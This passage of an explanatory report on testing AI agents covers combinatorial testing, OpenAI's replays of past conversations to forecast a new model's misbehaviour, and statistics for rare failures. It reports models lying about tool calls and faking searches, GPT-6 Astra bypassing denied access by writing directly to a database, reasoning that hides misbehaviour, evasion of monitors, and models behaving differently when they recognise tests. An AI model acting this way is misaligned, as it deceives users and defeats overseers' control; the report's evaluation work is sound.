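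Testers can calculate these scores from recorded runs without running the model again. They can also compare the records with the test plan to check whether the agent did what the test intended. For repeated runs, Bhardwaj adds an inconclusive verdict to pass and fail. A test passes only if the whole range within the margin of error is above the required success rate, fails only if the whole range is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. For example, if the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict.

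A tester can switch a permission on but can only ask a model to use a tool, so reaching a planned path can be difficult. Kahani and Bagherzadeh wrote requests that aimed to trigger each permitted use of a tool and each handover between agents. Even with several attempts, they saw only 54 of the 75 permitted uses and 36 of the 48 handovers. The workflows' owners could not have learned about the missing ones from passing the original task tests.

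### Mapping which tools can feed which

An agent's tools also form combinations, because the output of one can become the input of another. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) maps these links to find agents that send out more data than the user asked for.

1. It compares the type of data each tool returns with the type each other tool accepts, and discards pairs that don't fit.
2. A language model checks whether the remaining links make sense, based on the tools' descriptions.
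3. The software searches the resulting graph for every chain, without loops, that starts with a tool that reads private data and ends with one that sends data to somebody else.
4. It writes five user requests for each chain, which ask for only some of the data.
5. It tracks the rest of the data through the run, and three models vote on whether any of it that reached the end was needed for the task.

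For the invoice agent, the graph might include a chain from the mailbox through the supplier records to an outgoing email. A tester could then ask the agent to email a supplier one payment date and check whether the email also includes the supplier's bank details. The graph would also show that text from an incoming email, such as a forged invoice, can reach the payment tool.

Lin, Wu and colleagues built four agents from real tools, with GPT-5.1 as the model. They found 608 chains, and 347 of these (57%) exposed unnecessary data at least once, but only 38% of individual requests did. A tester who tried only one request per chain would have found about two-thirds of the leaking chains, which is another reason to repeat tests.

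The graph contained 301 correct links and 11 false ones, and it missed 20. The missing links mostly involved unusual data formats or connections that the tools' descriptions left out. One missing link can remove several chains from the graph that an agent may still follow in use. The graph also covers only tools, so it would give the invoice agent the same chains with and without an approval step. The company would therefore need to test the riskiest chains in several configurations from the array.

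### Language has no natural list of values

The main objection to using combinatorial testing on agents has two parts. First, covering arrays need settings with a short list of distinct values, which permissions and connectors have but emails, invoices and instructions don't. Second, the finding that small combinations trigger nearly all failures comes from ordinary software, and researchers have yet to establish it for language-model agents.

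Ordinary software has a milder form of the list problem. A payment can be any amount, so testers divide amounts into ranges and assume that the program treats every amount in a range alike. A similar assumption is risky for language. The invoice agent's month-end prompt is one value in the array, but it could be worded in thousands of ways. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, the model attacked outside targets far more often with one set of instructions than with the other, though a tester might have recorded both as "internet access not granted".

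Researchers have tried other ways to build the list. *RACC* (2026) extracts safety concepts from a model's internal activity and measures how many pairs of them a set of prompts combines. This avoids relying on a tester's imagination, but the quality of the list then depends on the extraction method. *STELLAR* (2026) describes prompts by their features, which have too many combinations to test them all. It therefore searches for failures and compares this search with other methods, including a sample based on four-way combinations.

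Whether small combinations are enough depends partly on where the fault is. The scaffold is ordinary code, so the older finding probably applies to it. This code also needs more testing. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the agents' own tests ran 44% of the lines that handle a model's output and caught 34% of the faults that the researchers planted there. Coverage was generally better where the possible values were limited than where they were open-ended. The researchers' new tests found 122 bugs in the scaffolds, 88 of them previously unknown.

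The evidence on models themselves is mixed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on every version of some mathematics problems with changeable names and numbers. The failures clustered around a small number of values, so a few tests might be enough to find them. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) shows that the effect of one setting can depend heavily on another. Wording the user's request in terms of security raised the share of relevant cases that Gemini 3 Flash caught from 52.8% to 67.4% under a neutral system prompt, but lowered it from 98.5% to 85.7% under a security-minded one. A pairwise array would include all four combinations of system prompt and request wording.

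*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) suggests that covering pairs or triples of settings may not be enough. It measures how different parts of a prompt act together on a model's output. When the prompt's template changed slightly, effects involving a few parts were fairly stable, while those involving many parts were unstable. If that instability causes failures, no array of pairs or triples would reliably find them. However, the variables in that study are pieces of text, not settings such as permissions.

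In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran the most direct test, giving four models questions about pictures. They degraded the picture in one of five ways and altered the spelling or layout of the question in one of five ways, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions, so they could check afterwards what any smaller set of tests would have found. For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed every test with one change alone failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed.

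If we count the type and strength of each change as separate settings, four in total, 25 tests cover every pair of values from different settings. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that different sets of 25 tests would have found for the two Qwen models.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43% to 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% to 57% |
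| Strongest changes first | 65% to 68% |
| Combinations that most often failed in other models | about 80% |

The array did better than chance but missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions, and starting with the strongest changes worked better. Wan and Wang explain that many failures were specific to particular combinations of all four settings. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Each strength level was also a separate alteration, so "strength 3" could change different letters from "strength 4". Some failures may therefore have depended on which letters changed, which an array of types and strengths could not capture.

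The result also depends on how the testers define a setting. If Wan and Wang had treated each altered picture and each altered question as a single value, they would have had two settings with 20 values each, and covering all pairs would have taken all 400 tests. Both definitions are legitimate, but a suite of 25 tests that covers 100% of pairs under the original definition would cover only about 6% under this one.

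Researchers could address the second part of the objection by doing for agents what Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo did for NASA's software. They would take a large set of real failures, remove one condition at a time and count how many conditions each failure needed. Anthropic came close to this when it replayed edited transcripts of its cybersecurity incidents. The replays also showed that the counting would be hard, because one of the conditions was an exercise that the model could no longer solve, and no list of settings had included that.

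## Replaying real use to predict failures before release

Covering arrays only combine settings that somebody has listed. OpenAI's deployment simulation partly avoids this problem by replaying past conversations with a new model. The conversations contain real users' instructions and odd requests, including ones that no tester would have thought to list. Because OpenAI samples the conversations at random, the share that goes wrong is also an estimate of how often the new model will fail in use, which a covering array can't provide.

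### How the replay works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method in five steps.

1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next response, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
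3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the grading instructions for every item on it. The share of responses that show a given fault becomes the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

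Suppose the company with the invoice agent wants to switch to a newly released model. It could take 5,000 past sessions, cut each one off after a request from a clerk or manager, and let the new model continue from there in a sealed copy of the system. If the new model picked the wrong supplier in 15 sessions, the company would forecast three such errors per 1,000 requests.

Freezing the graders stops the developer from adjusting them later to fit the results, but it doesn't make them accurate. A grader that misses a certain kind of wrong payment will miss it both before and after release, so the forecast will look correct.

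The method replays only one response per conversation, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted and what the model would have done next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates. Failures may be harder to predict for an agent that processes invoices all day than for a chat, because the agent's small errors can build up.

### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

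OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content or unsafe handling of sensitive conversations, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

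The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, then improved their software and registered new ones on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results, so the April forecasts were still a fair test of accuracy.

The researchers compared the replay with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which covers nine of the 20 categories and was taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was a no-change forecast, which assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

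When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures involved extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so they gave no basis for predicting a direction. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. Across all 20 categories, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

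The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

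Lies about tools tripled, and the replay predicted this increase almost exactly, while a no-change forecast would have missed it. The replay's worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

Over all 20 categories, the replay did not beat the no-change forecast. The registered test scored each forecast by how likely it made the observed counts. The replay scored better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, not all of them the ones where it scored better, and the replay came closer to the actual rate in 8 of these. It came closer in only 3 of the 9 categories whose rates changed less. When a rate barely changes, the previous rate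 is hard to improve on as a forecast, and any flaw in the simulation makes the replay's forecast worse.

A developer could still reasonably prefer the replay, because a no-change forecast, even one that is accurate on average, can't predict that a new model will be worse than the old one. But for routine faults that have been stable for several releases, the old rate is probably the better estimate, and it requires no further testing.

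The evidence that the replay gives better rates than the difficult prompts is weaker than it first looked. In the April version of the analysis, the replay scored better in 8 of 9 categories. The researchers then found an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and after they corrected it, the replay scored better in 6 of 9. The average still favoured the replay (p = 0.047), but the researchers had already seen the outcomes when they made the correction, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

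OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. For the invoice agent's most dangerous configuration, a forecast of one failure in 500 gave an expected loss of $8,000 a year. If the true rate were 1.5 times the forecast, the expected loss would be $12,000, which would hardly change the company's plans. At 21 times the forecast, it would be $168,000.

### Finding faults that nobody was tracking

Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1. The researchers later found the fault by running their audit on a replay of that model, so the method would have exposed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and the fault was fairly common. The researchers call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

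An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated that, with 700,000 conversations, this result rules out any new kind that occurs more often than about once in 35,000 responses. The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds, and that the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The second assumption could fail if a common fault looks like ordinary work. For example, an invoice agent might regularly round a disputed amount in the supplier's favour, and an auditing model might not flag any one invoice as odd.

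### Why the forecasts missed

A replay can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people ask the new model for different things. The researchers separated these two causes by also using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations.

When GPT-5.4 is replayed on its own conversations, the model and the inputs are the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rate must come from the simulated environment or from chance. Comparing this replay with a replay of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations measures the effect of changed inputs, since both use the same simulated environment.

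The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools also add error, because a web search may return different pages a month later. The two kinds of error can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate by luck, and fixing only one kind could make it worse.

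This agrees with the earlier evidence that the software around a model can change its results. It also means that a company can't just feed old invoices to a new model through any available test program. A sensible first check is to replay some sessions with the model already in use and see whether the simulation reproduces its known error rate. If it doesn't, the company should fix the simulation before trusting its forecasts.

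The small effect of changed inputs offers only limited reassurance, because the GPT-5 models followed one another within months in the same chat product and people probably used them in similar ways. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would work equally well after a sudden change in what a model can do.

They also found that rates in the typical category varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Sampling only the latest conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, but the system prompt also changed during those periods, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. For the invoice agent, using only recent data could also leave gaps in coverage, since a sample from the first two weeks of a month would contain none of the month-end rush.

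### Simulating the tools

ChatGPT conversations need only a few tools, while one task for a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. Recreating those files and services as they were during the original task may be impossible. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI addresses this with a tool simulator, a second language model that simulates each tool's replies. The researchers tried it on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex. Four aids made its replies more realistic.

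- The simulator could see the original session. If the new model made the same call as the old one, it could get the same reply, including any temporary failure of the service. This helps less when the new model takes a different route.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at that moment, and could run commands there that needed no network access.
- It could search a database of tool calls and replies from other sessions.
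- It had read-only access to online services, so it could check what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judging model the real and simulated versions of a task in random order and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots, and a different judge might do better.

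Comparing rates of misbehaviour provides a separate check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

For the invoice agent, the equivalent aids would be the original session, a copy of the accounts from that day, a store of past replies from the payment service, and read-only access to supplier records. The original session would be especially useful for reproducing timeouts. But if the old agent never tried to pay an invoice twice, there is no record of how the payment service responds to a second attempt, so the simulator has to generate a reply without a real example.

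### A later replay of coding tasks

OpenAI used the same approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra, when it replayed the 54,218 employee coding tasks mentioned earlier. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received on the same tasks. Less serious flags fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, though Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. In one flagged task, the user wanted fake accounts for testing. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it created them directly in the database without asking. An invoice agent might respond similarly if the accounting software rejected an entry.

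Sol is a fairly lenient standard of comparison, because OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in agentic coding, though it still did so rarely.

Some of the fall may also have occurred because the monitor missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor judged the replays from each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's separate tests found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. This problem could grow, because GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A company can rely less on written reasoning by checking the record of actions, which for payments means comparing each transfer with its invoice and approval.

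The sample also included only tasks whose conversation and files OpenAI could recover, so it may have left out much of the work that depends on outside services. OpenAI presents the results mainly as evidence about its own internal use, since customers use the model differently.

### Whether models recognise a replay

The researchers also tested whether a replay looks like a test to the model. They compared GPT-5.2's responses in real use, replays and standard tests on three measures. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. For the second, a monitor checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. For the third, a monitor checked the reasoning for any thoughts about how somebody might grade or oversee the model, which the researchers call metagaming.

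| Measure | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

Most of the standard tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the classifier mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

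The results were worse for coding agents with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Better models may be quicker to notice a missing file or a reply that doesn't fit. The judge mistook Astra's replay for the real session 42.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% in the earlier study, though that study used a different judge and model.

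OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behaviour. On the tasks where neither model showed any sign of this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is useful evidence that awareness doesn't explain the whole difference, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Awareness of being tested does not always improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In Anthropic's scenarios, models similarly caused more harm after they decided that a situation was unreal. Models that did better on OpenAI's test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though its rates did not match those in real use.

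### Replaying public conversations

Only the developer has its customers' conversations, so outside evaluators can't repeat the main study. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published.

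The researchers had newer models write a new final response to about 100,000 of these conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The forecasts from the old conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Replaying these conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations predate the fault.

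Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the error for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled, presumably because a grader who can't see the model's doubt can't easily tell that a confident answer hides it.

Public data also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the responses. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such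 as too much compliance. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. The judge may also favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

WildChat is much less useful for predicting agents' failures. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely linked to agents' work than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for all the misalignment categories, so it is better evidence that the errors were larger than of how much larger they were. A company with an invoice agent would probably learn more from a few hundred of its own sessions than from 100,000 public chats.

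### What past use can't show

The main study excluded traffic from enterprise accounts, the API, Codex and OpenAI's own employees, as well as temporary chats and every conversation with a file attached. An invoice agent would probably run through the API or an enterprise account and would read PDF invoices, so the study would have excluded its sessions for at least two reasons. The coding replays partly fill the gap in tool use, but they come from employees of one AI company.

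Replays are also limited when a connector is new. If the company adds the payments connector next month, none of its past sessions will contain a request to pay someone through it, because users had no reason to make one. The company could add the connector to old sessions and check whether the new model uses it without being asked. That would be a worthwhile test, but it wouldn't show how the agent handles real payment requests.

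Removing the approval step is slightly easier to test. The company could replay old sessions in which a clerk approved each payment and switch off the approval step in the simulation. The requests would be real, but people wrote them knowing that somebody would check the result. Without that check, they might write more careful instructions, or they might not change their habits.

A replay can also miss faults in how the new model compacts a session. The replay keeps the earlier part of the session as it was, so if the old model had already summarised that part, the new model works from the old model's summary. A new model that tends to drop payment holds from its own summaries would pass this test. To catch the fault, the company would have to start the replay before the compaction and let the new model write the summary.

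A random sample also contains few of the cases that matter most. Only 100 of the company's 100,000 invoices a year are paid without approval in a compacted context, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain about five. The company could instead pick out all 100 and replay each one ten times. If the true failure rate were one in 500 and the runs were independent, 1,000 runs would have about an 86% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with about 18% for a year of normal use. The runs wouldn't be fully independent, though, because each invoice is repeated ten times, and the repeats would reveal little about kinds of invoices the company has yet to receive.

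Even a replay of a million conversations is too small for still rarer failures, such as the one-in-ten-million case mentioned earlier. OpenAI suggests stratified sampling, which tests riskier cases more heavily and then corrects for having oversampled them, but this can help only if the old conversations contain something that could trigger the failure. OpenAI therefore still supplements the replays with adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to provoke failures.

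## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Replays and test suites often finish without producing the failure that matters most. A frequent failure would probably have appeared, so testers can use a clean result to set a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate rates far below that limit, they have to choose their cases differently or extrapolate from near misses.

### What a clean record shows

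If each of an agent's runs fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures in n runs can set this chance to 5% and solve for p to find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result.

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper confidence limit. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3. Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication, provided they have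 treated more than 30 patients.

For the invoice agent, 50 clean runs show only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. Showing that it is below one in 500 takes 1,500 clean runs, or about 1.3 million across all 864 configurations. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the upper limit on the estimated failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, 300 clean runs give a limit of 2% instead of 1%. As with the replays, repeated runs on the same invoice also provide less evidence than runs on different invoices.

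*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up limits from several configurations makes the total too pessimistic. Suppose two configurations each handle half of the work and each has 300 clean runs. Averaging their separate limits gives 1%. But if both failure rates were that high, both configurations would have to produce clean records by chance, which is less likely than one doing so. Treating the 600 runs together gives a limit of 0.5%.

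### Testing the dangerous combination on purpose

Suppose payments without approval in a compacted context are much rarer than in the earlier example, occurring in one session in 100,000, but the agent fails in one in ten of those sessions. This failure then occurs in one in a million sessions overall. A random sample of a million sessions would contain about ten with the dangerous combination, and there is a 37% chance that none of them would fail.

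If the company sets up the combination deliberately and runs it 100 times, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. The direct test needs one ten-thousandth as many runs and is far more likely to find the problem.

Stratified sampling, which OpenAI suggests for its replays, applies this idea to a whole test suite. After testing the riskier groups of cases more heavily, the tester weights each group's failure rate by its share of use:

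overall failure rate = sum over all groups of (share of use × failure rate in the group)

Suppose the company tests the dangerous combination in 100 runs and sees ten failures, then tests everything else in 900 runs and sees none. Dividing ten failures by 1,000 runs gives a failure rate of 1%. Weighting the dangerous combination's 10% failure rate by its share of use gives 0.00001 × 0.1, or one in a million, so the 1% estimate would be 10,000 times too high.

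This estimate can be no more reliable than the evidence about the other group. That group's 900 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.33%, over 3,000 times the dangerous combination's contribution. The expected losses are much closer, at up to 7 cents per invoice for the other group ($20 per failure) and 4 cents for the dangerous combination ($40,000 per failure). The company therefore has good reason to give the dangerous combination a tenth of the runs.

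*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents, recommends dividing scenarios in this way by task, interface and other features, then estimating how common each group is and how much harm a failure in it would do. These estimates can draw on logs, incident reports and expert judgement. A mistake about how common a group is doesn't affect the failure rate measured within it. If the dangerous combination turned out to be ten times more common than the company thought, it would contribute ten times as much to the overall rate, but its measured failure rate would still be one in ten. For a connector that nobody has used yet, the company can measure the failure rate but has to guess the share of use.

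### Reweighting individual failures

Importance sampling works for cases that don't fall into neat groups. The tester draws cases from a distribution that favours likely failures, then weights each failure.

weight = chance of drawing the case in real use ÷ chance of drawing it in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failures ÷ number of runs

If the test draws the dangerous combination half the time, each failure in it has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 would use the combination, and about 50 of those would fail. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 ÷ 1,000, which matches the true rate of one in a million.

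The weights can also make the estimate unstable. A single failure in an ordinary session, with a weight of about 2, would raise the estimate to about one in 500. The estimate is correct on average only if every case that could fail has some chance of being in the test, because a case that the test can never draw adds nothing to the estimate, however often it fails in use.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes an automatic way to find a suitable distribution for the variable mathematics problems mentioned earlier. The software starts with random values, records which ones appear in failures, and draws those values more often in the next round. It also keeps drawing some cases from the original distribution so that no weight can grow too large. On one problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. On another with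 Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it needed 4 to 16 times fewer. The reduction is largest when failures are concentrated. For example, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on one problem involved the fraction 2/7.

Testers can also use importance sampling when the input stays the same and only the model's response varies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an altered version of a model that misbehaves more readily, then weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

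They also found that testing each request once is a poor guide to what a model may do. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only the model's most likely response. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. These are small, older models, but a single test could likewise miss an error that an agent makes once in 1,000 attempts to pay the same invoice.

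The altered model may rarely produce some of the original's failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that those failures can have enormous weights, which make the estimate unreliable even though the test produces more failures overall. One safeguard is to compare two estimates with different weaknesses. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gets both estimates from a single batch of responses from an altered model. It calculates one by reweighting the failures and the other by extrapolating along a straight line from the altered model's failure rate back to the original's. A large gap between the two suggests that at least one is wrong.

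Some methods don't need an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift the testing budget towards unfinished responses that look likely to end in failure. The company could do something similar with whole sessions. It could pause each test session after compaction and, if the summary had dropped a payment hold, continue the session ten times, counting each copy as a tenth of a session.

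Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into several less rare ones. If one prompt in ten passes a first threshold of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and one in ten of those passes a third, then one prompt in 1,000 passes all three. The method needs only a model's responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It produced estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. However, those tests measured excessively long responses, which software can easily score, and used prompts from an artificial distribution. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

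### Forecasting from near misses

Most of these methods need the tests to produce some failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for predicting failures from a test set that may contain none. The method uses the elicitation probability, the chance that a given input produces a certain behaviour when the model is sampled once. If the agent would pay the wrong supplier in 3 out of 10,000 attempts at the same invoice, that invoice has an elicitation probability of 0.03%, and a tester who ran it once would almost certainly record a pass.

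The larger the number of inputs, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues define Qₚ(n) as the elicitation probability that only one input in n reaches or exceeds:

P(elicitation probability ≥ Qₚ(n)) = 1/n

This top-1/n quantile serves as the forecast for the worst of n inputs. The calculation has five steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test input, by repeated sampling or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words.
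2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a riskier input.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S(ψ), the share of inputs that score higher, and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the score that one input in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives a score of Q_ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a.
5. Convert this score back into a probability, Qₚ(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

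The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of S falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. They give a rough argument for this choice but rely mainly on how well it fits their data.

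The table shows an invented forecast for the invoice agent. To keep it simple, the line passes through two measured points instead of ten.

| Number of invoices | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

In a year with 100,000 invoices, the company should expect at least one on which the agent has about a one-in-50 chance of failing, even though the agent failed only once in 1,000 attempts on the worst test invoice.

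Small risks can also add up without any single bad input, as they did for the repeated form submissions described earlier. When the inputs have different elicitation probabilities, the chance of at least one failure across n of them is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment tested whether models would give out information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models from which Anthropic had trained them. All four are now several generations old. For each of 19 substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from small sets of these queries and checked the forecasts against much larger sets.

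Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, the figure was 72%. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250.

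The direction of the error matters more for safety, because a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. It tended to overestimate the risk, and the overestimates grew as the forecast reached further ahead.

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full responses and checked them for a key term. These forecasts were more accurate, with an average error of about a factor of 1.5.

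Another experiment varied one part of the configuration, the system prompt. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for different jobs and personalities, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. A forecast would be most useful when no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases, the forecasts' average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline. This is a modest improvement, and a multiple-choice answer may not match what an agent does with real tools.

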